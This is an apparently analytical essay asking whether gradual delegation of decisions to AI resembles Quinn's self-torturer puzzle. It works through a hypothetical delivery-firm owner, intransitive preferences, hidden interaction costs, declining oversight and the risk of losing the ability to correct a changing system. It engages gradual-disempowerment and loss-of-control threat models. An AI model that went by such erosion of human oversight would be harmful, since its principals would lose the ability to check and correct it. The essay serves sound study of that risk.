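# Does Step-by-Step Delegation to AI Have the Structure of the Self-Torturer Puzzle?

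## The self-torturer's dial and a principal who hands over decisions

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) presented a thought experiment about rational choice in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man turns up a pain dial one notch at a time for money. He has a good reason for each turn, but he ends up in a state he would give up all his winnings to escape. Philosophers disagree about where he goes wrong and whether any single turn is a mistake.

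Handing decisions to an artificial intelligence (AI) system can look like a similar series. An office manager lets a system draft replies to customers, later lets it send them, and later still lets it choose which customers get a reply. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for, and a handover is a step in which the principal gives the system one more kind of decision. How similar the two series are depends on whether each step goes unnoticed, whether the endpoint is clearly worse than the start, and whether the principal can undo the steps.

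### Quinn's case

Suppose that doctors have a device that sends electric current through the body in increments too small for a patient to feel. It has 1001 settings: 0, which is off, and 1 to 1000. A man agrees to wear it in a portable form. The terms, as they stand in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the version in Quinn's book *Morality and Action*, are these:

- The dial starts at 0.
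- At the start of each week he has a period of free testing, in which he may try out and compare different settings. Afterwards the dial goes back to its place.
- At any other time he has two options. He can stay put or advance the dial one setting, and he may advance only once a week.
- He may never retreat.
- Each advance earns him $10,000.

In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a restatement on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, the self-torturer can try every setting each week, so he can find out in the first week what 1000 feels like. If he accepts every offer, he reaches 1000 after 1000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, with $10,000,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him (an assumption that philosophers dispute), but settings far apart do not. At high settings, the pain is so bad that he would gladly return the whole fortune to be at 0 again.

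White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that the device causes constant pain for the rest of the man's life, which helps explain how small increments of current can add up to so much. If he has decades to live, the pain need not be especially intense at any one moment to ruin them. He would willingly give back the money to switch off the device, which would put him back where he started, with no money and no pain, but nineteen years older. However, the rules do not allow this.

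### Preferences that run in a circle

Someone who prefers B to A, and C to B, ordinarily prefers C to A as well. Such preferences are called transitive, and orthodox theories of rational choice require preferences to be transitive. The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1000 over 999. Transitivity would require him to prefer 1000 to 0, but he prefers 0 to 1000.

Each of the self-torturer's judgements looks sound when he makes it. To compare any two settings i and j, with j the higher, he asks whether the extra pain at j is worth $10,000 × (j − i). Between neighbouring settings he can feel no extra pain, so he prefers the higher one and its extra $10,000. Between 0 and 1000 the extra pain is a lifetime of it, so he prefers 0 even though 1000 would bring him $10,000,000. He can't predict the pain at 1000 by adding up the differences he feels between neighbouring settings,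 because each of them is zero.

A circle of this kind can arise with only three settings. In Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), a popular retelling, a man may prefer setting 51 to setting 4 because of the money, and 103 to 51 for the same reason, without preferring 103 to 4. This matters for the comparison with a principal, who is likely to make ten or twenty large handovers rather than a thousand tiny ones.

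The self-torturer's preferences form a circle, so he has no best place to stop. At every setting from 0 to 999 he would rather be one notch higher, and at 1000 he would rather be at 0.

The common-sense advice is still to turn the dial for a while, collect a good sum and stop before the pain gets bad. It is hard to explain why this is rational. White asks what is irrational about going all the way to 1000 if every step made sense, and how the man can be right to stop at 300 when 301 feels the same and pays $10,000 more. An answer must also respect a principle that the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman call non-segmentation, because denying it amounts to denying that there is a puzzle. The principle is that if the man is offered a single choice between two neighbouring settings, with nothing to follow, he may reasonably take the higher one.

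The usual answer, which Quinn favoured, is that the man should plan where to stop. Rather than comparing adjacent settings, he should compare ones far enough apart for him to feel the difference, say 0, 50, 100 and so on. In White's illustration, he finds that 300 is better than every lower setting in this series and that 350 is worse than some earlier one, so he plans to stop at 300, with $3,000,000. The plan gives him a reason to refuse 301 because, on Quinn's view, a reasonable strategy still binds him if he correctly foresaw all the facts when he adopted it.

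White thinks this explains too little. A man who never made a plan breaks no plan by going to 1000, but he has surely gone wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman locate the fault in the whole pattern of choices. A relatively pain-free life is a vague aim that no single notch defeats, so the man can fail at it without making any choice that is irrational on its own. White thinks this leaves open how the aim bears on the choice in front of him. He proposes that the man may take a step only if it could have formed part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not he made one. This rule applies only if the man knew enough at the start to plan the whole series and nothing relevant has since changed in ways he could not have foreseen.

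### From one more bite to one more decision

Quinn thought that most people are like the self-torturer in one way or another. One more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't make anyone look fatter, but eating very many bites does. White tells the same story about a doughnut shop on the way to his train.

Delegation to AI fits easily into this list because writers on gradual disempowerment describe it as a series of small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the source of the term, that incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any abrupt takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a route by "accumulated delegation", in which single decisions could be reasonable while their combined effects weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise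 objectives. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain of causes in a future that nobody has observed, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Once an institution treats human deliberation as an inefficiency, deeper delegation becomes the rational choice. Human capacity then atrophies, people can no longer contest what the system decides, and the loss becomes irreversible.

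Two forum essays apply the idea to a single person. *The Comfort Trap* uses the term "micro-hand-off" for the small transfers in which a tool first suggests a paragraph, then fills in the routine parts of a job, then sends the result and books the follow-up meeting. Each one saves time, which makes the downside hard to notice. In *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a writer tries to list his decisions from one week and cannot cleanly separate those he made from those he only approved. The assistant had made about two hundred small decisions, all of them correct in his view, but he had never agreed to the overall transfer they added up to.

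That writer also gives odds, which is rare in this literature. He is about 80 percent confident that successful delegation reinforces further delegation and that good advice drives the loop, but perhaps 40 percent confident that the loop ends in meaningful long-term disempowerment. His doubt comes from an objection he mostly accepts, that people have always handed small matters to maps, calculators and doctors, and few of them regret it. The numbers are one person's guesses from his own week, but the gap between them matters because the self-torturer's predicament requires something to be wrong with the endpoint, and he is much less sure of that than of the steps leading to it.

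*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, by a co-author of the Kulveit paper, offers the closest published comparison to the dial. It likens AI to a button that pays $1,000,000 a press and warms the earth by a fraction of a degree each time. As on the dial, each step brings a fixed reward and a small harm that accumulates. But the person who presses the button keeps all the money, while other people bear most of the harm, so he can have transitive preferences and still keep pressing. The button therefore describes a conflict between many people, whereas the self-torturer's case is a puzzle about one mind because he bears all the harm himself.

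A brief search found no work that compares AI delegation with the self-torturer by name. The delivery firm example below and the comparison of its owner with the self-torturer are therefore this report's own reasoning. The works on AI support only the claims attributed to them.

### The owner of a delivery firm

A hypothetical owner of a small delivery firm with a dozen vans buys an AI system that can make business decisions and carry them out. Every quarter she gives it one more kind of decision. She starts with routes, then adds drivers' schedules, fuel and repairs, prices, complaints and refunds, contracts with suppliers, which customers to serve, borrowing, and hiring and dismissal. In the tenth quarter she lets it decide whether to sell the firm. After two and a half years, she still owns the business and signs what the law requires her to sign, but the system makes all ten kinds of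 decision.

Her position has the self-torturer's structure if she prefers each state to the one before it but also prefers the start to the endpoint. The first condition means that she would rather delegate three decisions to the system than two, and ten rather than nine.

| | The self-torturer | The owner of the delivery firm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of step | One notch in a thousand, all equal | One kind of decision in ten, very unequal |
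| Payment per step | $10,000 every time | Saved hours and perhaps lower costs, with no guarantee |
| Knowledge of the endpoint | He can feel setting 1000 in the first week | She can describe the endpoint but has never lived in it |
| Chance to test | Free, every week, at any setting | Easy for some decisions, slow or impossible for others |
| Right to retreat | None, ever | She may take any decision back, at a cost that may grow |
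| Does the chooser change? | He grows richer and hurts more; nothing in the case weakens his judgement | She may lose practice and may come to check less |
| Does the device change? | No | Yes, whenever the supplier changes the system |

In the rows about steps and payments, the two cases differ in more than the number of steps, ten against a thousand. The dial's notches differ only in position, but the owner hands over different sorts of decisions, such as routes and the sale of the firm, and she knows in which quarter she gave up each. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes levels of control and holds that losing it at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it higher up. An owner who no longer plans routes can still decide what sort of firm she runs. Her ten steps go from the lower levels to the highest, while the dial has only one level.

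The owner also gains more from some handovers than from others. Routes come up every morning, so delegating them saves her time every day. An offer for the firm may arrive once in ten years, so delegating the reply saves her almost no time. The self-torturer gets $10,000 for every notch, and his reason to advance is weaker at notch 999 than at the start only because $10,000 means less to a man with nearly ten million. The owner's reason could run out at the eighth or ninth handover. She would then need another reason to continue, such as habit or a competitor that has already delegated everything.

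The weekly test works for the self-torturer because he feels the pain at once. He can turn the dial to 1000, feel it and turn it back, though he still has to imagine living with it for decades. The owner can test routes in much the same way, by running the system's plan for a week and comparing fuel and delivery times. With hiring, she must wait a year or more to see who stays. A week of full delegation would show her very little, because the harms that people fear from it, lost skill and lost oversight, take time to appear.

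White's rule applies only to someone who could have planned the whole series at the outset. In the first quarter the owner knows roughly what the system can do with routes, but she has little idea how well it will judge a buyer for the firm two years later. A detailed plan for all ten quarters may therefore be beyond her, but she could still make a loose one, such as never handing over the last two decisions.

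The two cases seem to differ most in whether a decision can be reversed. The rules forbid the self-torturer from ever going back. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in decision support, identifies the opposite premise in standard theories of delegation, which hold that delegation is imperfect but the organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. The owner formally has that right and can switch the system off tomorrow, but she cannot assume that she will then plan routes, set prices and choose drivers as well as she did before. No rule fixes in advance what it would take for her to resume a decision and make it equally well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* counts disempowerment as permanent only if realistic means to restore human influence are permanently absent, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough.

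A series of handovers may alter the judgement the owner uses to assess them, which the dial does not do to the self-torturer. After 500 notches he is in more pain, but the weekly test still lets him return to 0 and compare it with his current setting. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes an actor at the rate at which its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's outputs drive that rate. So even if a check at launch finds that no single answer can do much harm, later conversations will change how much harm an answer can do. If the owner resembles that user, her approval of the ninth handover is weaker evidence than her approval of the first, because she has learned from eight quarters of good results not to look closely.

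The principal in the example is more alert than many real principals because she makes each handover on purpose and on a known date. The writer who lost track of his week reports no moment when he decided to hand anything over, only a long run of small approvals.

The last row concerns the device. Each notch on the dial always delivers the same current, so the self-torturer can hold his pain steady by staying at the same setting. The supplier of the owner's system, however, can replace the model, change its price or connect it to new tools, so the system that sets her prices in the tenth quarter may differ from the one she entrusted them to in the fourth. An update may improve or worsen her position even in a quarter when she hands over no decisions.

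## Conceptual argument: must each step be unnoticeable?

The owner of the delivery firm deliberately handed over pricing in a particular quarter, so she knows when she did it. The self-torturer, by contrast, cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next. If Quinn's puzzle arises only when the steps are unnoticeable, the owner's case is not an instance of it, however badly her ten quarters turn out. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s over whether the puzzle needs unnoticeable steps, and even over whether a series of them is possible.

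### How neighbouring settings can feel the same

Quinn's description can sound contradictory. If 0 feels the same as 1, 1 the same as 2, and so on, it seems that 0 must feel the same as 1000. This reasoning has the form of the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so removing grains one at a time should still leave a heap when only one grain remains.

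The reasoning would be sound for a relation such as "weighs exactly the same as": if A weighs the same as B, and B the same as C, then A weighs the same as C. "Feels the same as" may not work this way, because it depends on what a person can detect when he compares two things. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, describe several ways it can fail. The dial may have far more settings than the man has distinct feelings. If he can tell apart twenty levels of discomfort, most of the 1001 settings will produce the same level as their neighbours. The pain at a setting may also depend on the current he felt just before, so that 751 feels like 750 to a man who comes from 750 but not to a man who comes straight from 0. Or his memory may blend the earlier feeling into the later one whenever the two are close.

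The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou mentions a similar effect with colours in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015). Diana Raffman had proposed that a viewer may put two patches into different colour categories when judging each alone, but into the same category when judging them as a pair. A long row of patches can then run from one colour to another even though no two neighbours, seen together, look like different colours.

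### The objection from indirect comparison

On all of these explanations, something could change between neighbouring settings that a side-by-side comparison misses. A man might detect it by indirect comparison, comparing each of the two settings with a third. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's example, when the man goes straight from 0 to 750, he reports "great pain" 51 times in a hundred and "very great pain" 49 times. When he goes straight from 0 to 751, the figures are reversed. When he moves back and forth between 750 and 751, he gives each report exactly half the time at both settings. He can't tell the two settings apart by comparing them with each other, but he can by comparing each with 0.

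Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, had already used a record of this kind against Quinn. They give the self-torturer a trial period in which he tries the settings in different orders and describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then receives a report of how often he used each description at each setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, illustrate the argument with a self-torturer who calls one setting moderately painful 3.7 percent of the time and the next one up 4 percent of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy hold that he would be unreasonable to ignore such a difference. He should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, so he has a reason, however small, not to move.

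Voorhoeve and Binmore give a short proof of this point. Suppose that each setting has a certain probability of producing each level of discomfort, and that two settings feel the same only if all these probabilities match. If every setting feels the same as the one before it, the probabilities at 0 match those at 1, those at 1 match those at 2, and so on up to 1000. But the man feels no discomfort at 0 and terrible pain at 1000. So at least one pair of neighbouring settings must feel different, however small the increments of current. The proof holds even if the man's senses are coarse. If someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, a meter that registers only whole kilovolts will still change from 0 to 1 at one of those steps.

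Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the man may care only about how he feels now. Then, if two settings feel alike to him now, it does not matter that he would describe them differently at other times. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the man will wear the device for the rest of his life. If he will be in moderate pain 4 percent of the time instead of 3.7 percent, he has some reason to care, even if he can't pick out the extra moments.

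The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that no step ever makes any difference. But it gives the man only a very small reason to stop. Voorhoeve and Binmore's own table for settings 10 and 11 makes this clear:

| | Setting 10 | Setting 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Chance of no discomfort at a given moment | 82% | 81% |
| Chance of slight discomfort at a given moment | 18% | 19% |

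The man now has to ask whether one more percentage point of slight discomfort is worth $10,000, and many people would say it is. Andreou's wording of the case already allows for this, because she adds to Quinn's description that the man may at least be unable to tell with any confidence, from his feelings alone, whether he has moved up a setting. That can be true even if he has a full statistical report.

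### A loss he can barely notice

Most philosophers in this debate accept that the puzzle does not need imperceptible steps, and Tenenbaum and Raffman say so explicitly. It seems just as reasonable to accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum of money when one can feel the increase as when it is unnoticeable, and still to prefer poverty to lasting agony. Andreou describes the steps in Quinn's series as "unnoticeable or barely noticeable differences" and assumes no more than that in her own account. White allows in passing that the increases may be barely perceptible. Voorhoeve and Binmore credit the barely noticeable version to Erik Carlson, who revised Quinn's case in 1996, and they treat it as the more serious challenge.

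Arntzenius and McCarthy object to this version too. Each payment is worth less to a man who is already rich, so at some point he will prefer to avoid even a slight increase in pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the pain may become unbearable before he reaches that point, depending on how fast the pain adds up and how fast money loses its value for him. If money loses its value too quickly, the experimenter can raise the payment at every step. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest the same change, since a man choosing between $9,900,000 and $9,910,000 may regard the two sums as much the same.

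Nobody pays the owner more at each step in this way, and the last decisions she hands over may save her very little. Her case would be closer to the self-torturer's if her supplier cut its price each time she delegated a new kind of decision.

Voorhoeve and Binmore also suggest that the self-torturer uses similarity-based decision-making, an idea they draw from work by Amos Tversky and Ariel Rubinstein. A person who compares two options on two measures first looks for an option that is better on both. If there is none, he looks for a measure on which the options are nearly the same, ignores it and decides by the other. He weighs one measure against the other only if this fails. The self-torturer finds the pain at neighbouring settings nearly the same and the money clearly different, so he decides by the money without asking whether $10,000 is worth the extra pain. When he compares settings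 0 and 1000, the pain is no longer similar, so he has to weigh it against the money, and the pain outweighs the money.

This procedure can produce a circle of preferences among three options. Suppose an employer scores job applicants for intelligence and experience. X scores 2 and 6, Y scores 3 and 4, and Z scores 4 and 2. The employer ignores a difference of one point, and when two applicants differ by more than that on both measures, he goes by intelligence. X and Y are similar in intelligence, so he chooses X, who has more experience. Y and Z are also similar in intelligence, so he chooses Y for the same reason. But X and Z are two points apart in intelligence, so he chooses Z. He prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Tversky got experimental subjects to choose in circles of this kind.

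A person's preferences can form a circle even when every step is easy to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Jay, who is choosing among three jobs. The first is very stimulating and badly paid, the second is fairly stimulating and decently paid, and the third is dull and very well paid. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each time the difference in pay is too small to make him give up the more interesting work. But he prefers the third to the first, because the difference in pay between those two is large enough to make him choose the dull job. A principal could have similar preferences about delegating to an AI system. She might prefer sharing decisions with it to making them all herself, and prefer delegating everything to sharing, because each step saves her a lot of time and takes away only some control.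 Yet she might prefer making every decision herself to making none, because that difference in control is too large to ignore. Her preferences would then form a circle with only two steps between the extremes, and she would notice both.

Voorhoeve and Binmore think that someone who reasons like this has made a mistake and should revise her preferences. Because the procedure saves effort and most situations are not set up to exploit it, they do not call it foolish in general. In a situation like the self-torturer's, they recommend valuing every setting against the same starting point. Suppose the man would need $60,000 to be as well off staying at 0 as moving to setting 11, and would pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 and avoid setting 749. Then 11 is better than 749, although 749 comes with $7,490,000. Since this method gives every setting a number, it cannot produce circular preferences. They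 add that when Tversky told his subjects their choices were intransitive, the subjects generally thought they had made a mistake.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reject this conclusion because it conflicts with their principle of non-segmentation. Once each setting has a number, there must be some setting at which the man has to refuse the money for moving to the next, even if nobody will ever offer him another step. They test this with the example of Barry, who has chronic back pain. A trustworthy researcher offers him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. Many such injections would ruin his life, but he will get only one. It is hard to believe that he must refuse just because his pain has reached a certain level.

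This disagreement is about whether the self-torturer's preferences are rational. For the comparison with delegation, it matters more that people can have such preferences even when they notice every step. White sides with Tenenbaum and Raffman on the puzzle but agrees with Voorhoeve and Binmore that the trouble comes partly from how the man compares each setting with the one before it, so that his baseline shifts with every step. An owner who asks each quarter only whether the next handover would improve on the present arrangement is doing the same.

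### Three explanations of a bad series of good steps

A series of steps can be bad overall even though each step looks good, and circular preferences are only one possible explanation. The steps may also interact, so that each one increases the loss from the next. Or the chooser may not see the losses, or may give them too little weight because they come later. These explanations call for different remedies, and simple arithmetic is enough to tell them apart.

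Let V(n) be the true value to the owner of having handed over n kinds of decision. The nth handover changes that value by V(n) − V(n − 1). The ten changes add up to V(10) − V(0), because the terms in between cancel. So if each handover is a true net gain, measured from the position in which she makes it, she must end up better off than she started.

This result does not apply to the self-torturer because no such numbers fit his circular preferences. V(1000) would have to be both higher and lower than V(0). If the owner's positions have values and she ends up worse off, at least one of her handovers lowered the value of her position at the time. She either misjudged that handover or made it for some other reason.

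An owner can misjudge a step by ignoring how it interacts with other steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that each handover gains her 3 units, and that n handovers lose her 0.4n² units in total. This loss consists of 0.4 for each handover and a further 0.8 for every pair of handovers. The extra loss might arise because she can check the system's routes against the drivers' schedules while she still plans one of them, but not once she has handed over both. If she judged each handover as if it were the only one, she would see a gain of 3 and a loss of 0.4, and she would make all ten. But the tenth handover forms a pair with each of the nine before it, so it actually loses her 7.6.

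| Handovers | True cost of the latest one | True total value | A quarter of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 6.0 | −1.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 6.8 | −5.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7.6 | −10.0 | 1.9 |

If the owner sees the full cost, she stops after four handovers, because the fourth gains her 3 and costs 2.8, while the fifth would cost 3.6. She ends up 5.6 better off than at the start. Interaction does not harm her in this case because she takes it into account.

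Now suppose that she sees only a quarter of each step's cost. Even the tenth handover seems to cost 1.9, less than the 3 it gains her, so she makes all ten. She counts 30 in gains and 10 in costs and thinks she is 20 units ahead, but the real cost is 40, so she has lost 10. She was best off after the fourth handover and fell below her starting point at the eighth, and she could not tell either from the costs she saw. She would still make all ten if she saw any fraction below about 39 percent. If she saw half, she would make seven and be indifferent about the eighth. After seven she would still be slightly better off than at the start.

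Delay can have the same effect as concealment. The Stanford entry describes a woman who wants to save for a decent retirement but spends each contribution on one more small indulgence. People give less weight to rewards the further off they are, and in many experiments they come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one as the small one gets close. The woman prefers saving when both rewards are far away and spending when the money is in her hand. An owner might likewise know how much skill will be lost through a handover but give that loss only a quarter of its weight, because it is two years away and the saved hours come this month. The owner's preferences would then change over time, whereas the self-torturer's stay the same throughout.

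An owner who ends at −10 because she saw only a quarter of the cost has made an ordinary misjudgement, so hers is not a case of Quinn's puzzle. One way to tell the two cases apart is to compare the endpoint with the start. The self-torturer can judge, even in the first week, that 1000 is worse than 0, whereas the misjudging owner thinks ten handovers are 20 units better than none. Voorhoeve and Binmore's method of valuing every position against the start does not help her, because her figures for the later positions are wrong.

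The other test is to tell the owner the true costs. If she had misjudged them, she will wish she had stopped at four. The self-torturer already has the facts and still prefers each setting to the one below it. An owner who saw the table above and still wanted the fifth handover for its own sake would be much more like him.

### Andreou's environmental version

Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006) was an earlier attempt to apply the puzzle to a real problem. Andreou argues that destructive conduct towards the environment can flourish even without a conflict of interests, which is a common explanation for pollution. The button that pays whoever presses it and warms the earth is an example of such a conflict. Without one, a single agent can still ruin its surroundings if the effect of each act is negligible and the agent follows preferences that are informed,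 understandable and intransitive. The agent may be one person or a "unified collective", a group that acts as one.

The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), which connects Quinn's puzzle and Andreou's work to emissions, uses an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. He imagines taking a gas-guzzling car for a drive just for fun. The drive gives him some pleasure and, in normal circumstances, makes no meaningful difference to the climate. The same is true of the next drive, so he can use the same reason each time, as the self-torturer does.

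If Andreou is right, competition is not necessary for excessive delegation. Even an organisation with a single will and no rivals could delegate too much, making one handover after another past the point where it should have stopped.

However, her argument requires informed preferences, and people who damage the environment do not always have them. A society that burns coal without knowing how this affects the climate resembles the owner who sees a quarter of her costs. Once people know the facts and continue because each further tonne makes no difference, the case is closer to Quinn's. An owner who delegates to a new kind of AI system probably does not know the full cost at first, and she may never reach the stage where she knows it and continues anyway.

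### The act, the gain and the loss

A handover can be conspicuous and still be like a notch on the self-torturer's dial. The owner can name and date each handover, but the self-torturer also knows exactly how many steps he has taken, because he turns the dial once a week and gets $10,000 each time. He just can't feel the pain that each step adds. A fair comparison of the two cases therefore has to separate the act, the gain and the loss.

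| | One notch on the dial | One handover | Slightly less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Deliberate, once a week | Deliberate, with a name and a date | Often not a decision at all |
| The gain | $10,000 | Saved time, large for some decisions and small for others | A minute or so |
| The loss | More pain, too little to feel | Lost practice, which she may not feel for months | Now and then a mistake that gets through |

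On this division, a handover can be quite like a notch. The owner knows that she has handed over pricing and feels the benefit at once, but she may not notice that she is getting worse at setting prices, because she no longer sets any. Whether people notice that they are losing a skill is an empirical question. The owner has no weekly test like the self-torturer's, so she can find out whether she can still set prices only by setting some and seeing how they do.

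Handovers are also far fewer and more varied than notches. Gradually checking the system's work less often seems a closer match to the puzzle, because the steps can be tiny and the same reason applies to each.

### Is checking less often like turning the dial?

Suppose the system writes a hundred replies to customers a day and gets two wrong. At first the owner reads all hundred before they go out and catches both mistakes. Each week after that, she reads one fewer reply per day, until after a hundred weeks she reads none.

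The size of the steps fits Quinn's case very well. Each week's change lets through an extra 0.02 mistakes a day, or one more every fifty days, which she cannot notice from one week to the next. Over the whole series, mistakes reaching customers rise from none to two a day. The loss takes the same form as in Voorhoeve and Binmore's table, where neighbouring settings differ slightly in probability.

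But if the only benefit of checking is catching mistakes, the series can't end badly unless each step is bad too. Suppose that reading a reply takes one minute, and that an unread reply has a 2 percent chance of containing a mistake that takes 30 minutes to fix. Each unread reply then adds 0.6 minutes of repairs on average, so she saves 0.4 minutes by not reading it. Over a hundred replies she saves 40 minutes a day, and the endpoint is better than the start. If a mistake takes 80 minutes to fix, the average is 1.6 minutes, and she loses 0.6 minutes with every reply she leaves unread, so she should read them all. She has no reason to stop partway in either case.

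Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss the same structure in smoking. If each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to lung cancer, then every cigarette is the same choice, and orthodox theory allows a person with stable preferences only to smoke every time or never to smoke. They find this absurd, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits for her health seems perfectly rational. They take it as evidence that the problem lies in a conflict between a person's attitude to each small risk and her attitude to the total. An owner might feel such a conflict too. She may not mind one more mistake every fifty days but find two a day unacceptable for her firm's reputation, even though she has worked out that they take less time than checking.

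Her position becomes more like the self-torturer's if checking replies also teaches her what customers complain about and how the system tends to go wrong. She would learn almost as much from reading fifty-nine replies a day as from sixty, but if she read none, she would soon know very little. Tenenbaum and Raffman's memo example has the same form. One more second on the web never stops a person from finishing the memo, but enough of them will. Staying in touch with the firm is a vague aim of this kind, and the owner can fail at it without ever skipping a check that mattered on its own.

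The self-torturer's pain grows as he turns the dial, but the owner's evidence of mistakes shrinks as she checks less. When she reads every reply, she sees two mistakes a day. At fifty replies she sees one a day, and at ten she sees one every five days. The system makes as many mistakes as before, and more of them reach customers. If she judges by what she sees, she will conclude that it is improving and that she can safely check even less. Complaints may correct her, but only if customers notice the mistakes and bother to write. In this respect she is like the owner who sees a quarter of her costs, except that the fraction of mistakes she sees shrinks as she checks less.

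The principal may also never have chosen the series of steps. Quinn's self-torturer decides every week and knows that he will face the same decision again, but a principal who reads a little less of the AI's work each week may not remember how much she read a year ago. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets each earlier step, believes that his pain comes from an injury and does not expect another offer. He ends up in the same agony, but his choices seem rational given what he knows. A principal whose checking gradually declines may be more like him than like Quinn's self-torturer. If so, the fault is in her memory or her records, and it would be unfair to accuse her of preferring each step while knowing where the steps lead.

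By keeping records, she could regain what the self-torturer gets from his weekly test. Every day she could read ten replies chosen at random, whatever else she stops reading. If the system made two mistakes per hundred replies, she would find about six in a thirty-day month, give or take two or three by chance. If it began to make twice as many, she would find about twelve. She could then compare any month with the first, an indirect comparison of the sort that Arntzenius and McCarthy recommend. But the count depends on her ability to spot mistakes. If she is losing that as well, she will find fewer every month and think the system is improving.

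## Conceptual argument: is full delegation clearly worse than none?

The self-torturer himself judges setting 1000 to be worse than 0, and he can confirm this every week. If he didn't mind setting 1000, turning the dial all the way would not be puzzling.

Once the owner of the delivery firm has delegated all ten kinds of decision, she may or may not be worse off than at the start. That depends partly on whether she cares only about results or wants to make the decisions herself, and on whether the system keeps working well or changes when she can no longer correct it. She may also have changed so much that she now approves of a state she once wanted to avoid.

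### An owner who cares only about results

Suppose that the system makes every kind of decision better than the owner does and will keep doing so, and that she cares only about profit and free time. In *Second-Order Decisions*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023) recommends choosing the way of handling decisions, such as following a rule or delegating, that minimises the cost of making decisions plus the cost of mistakes. Say that deciding takes hours worth $1,000 a week to the owner and that her mistakes cost $600 a week. With the system, the figures are $100 and $400, so her total falls from $1,600 to $500.

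Sunstein warns that no single scale can measure all these burdens, which include boredom, stress and guilt as well as financial costs. That doesn't matter for this owner, because the system does better on everything she cares about. Full delegation is therefore better for her than none, so her case doesn't have the structure of the self-torturer puzzle.

### An owner who wants to run her own firm

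People sometimes want to take responsibility for a decision even if someone else would make it better. Sunstein treats giving up responsibility as a different kind of loss from wasted time or mistakes. The owner may have started her firm because she wanted to be in charge of something, and the system can't give her that by making better decisions.

Whether a puzzle remains depends on how this value attaches to her decisions. Suppose she would pay $500 a month to keep setting prices herself and $2,000 to keep choosing her drivers. She can compare each sum with what she would gain by delegating that decision, and delegate only where the gain is larger. If she does this correctly, she will never end up worse off than at the start.

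But she may value running the firm as a whole, which is more than making any one kind of decision. An owner who stops planning routes still runs her firm, and so does one who also stops planning drivers' schedules. Running a firm is the kind of vague aim that Tenenbaum and Raffman attribute to the self-torturer. She can know all the facts, judge correctly that each handover improves results and does little harm to her aim, and still prefer running the firm to having none of its decisions left to make. Of the four versions of her endpoint, this one is closest to Quinn's case. A better system makes her problem worse, because it increases the gain from each handover without serving her aim.

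But her steps are large, and she will probably notice when the tenth handover takes her from making one kind of decision to making none. What she values may also survive without her deciding anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a framework in which people keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A system that reliably treats the firm's drivers decently would preserve what she values if she cares about how they are treated, but not if she cares about making the decisions herself.

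*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI chat systems, makes a similar distinction. It holds that deferring to an AI does not by itself disempower a person, but does so if it leads her to perceive reality wrongly, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act against her values. By this standard, the owner who wants only results loses nothing by delegating, while the owner who wants to run her firm loses something once she has delegated so much that she no longer runs it, even if every report she receives is accurate.

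### A system that may change

In another version, the system decides well in the tenth quarter and the owner is content. But it may fail later, or the supplier may alter it, when she no longer knows enough to correct it. The problem with her endpoint is this risk, whereas the self-torturer is in pain as soon as he reaches setting 1000.

Much depends on her ability to correct the system. Suppose full delegation saves her $50,000 a year, but each year there is a 5 percent chance that the system begins to make seriously bad decisions. This costs her $100,000 if she can spot the trouble and take over, but otherwise she loses the firm, which is worth $2,000,000.

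| | She can still correct the system | She can no longer correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss in the first year | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Balance | +$45,000 | −$50,000 |

The system is equally reliable in both columns. Without the ability to correct it, she breaks even only if the yearly chance of failure is 2.5 percent, and she can hardly learn from experience whether the actual risk is above or below that. She would probably get through five years without a failure whether the yearly risk was 5 percent (a 77 percent chance) or 2.5 percent (an 88 percent chance).

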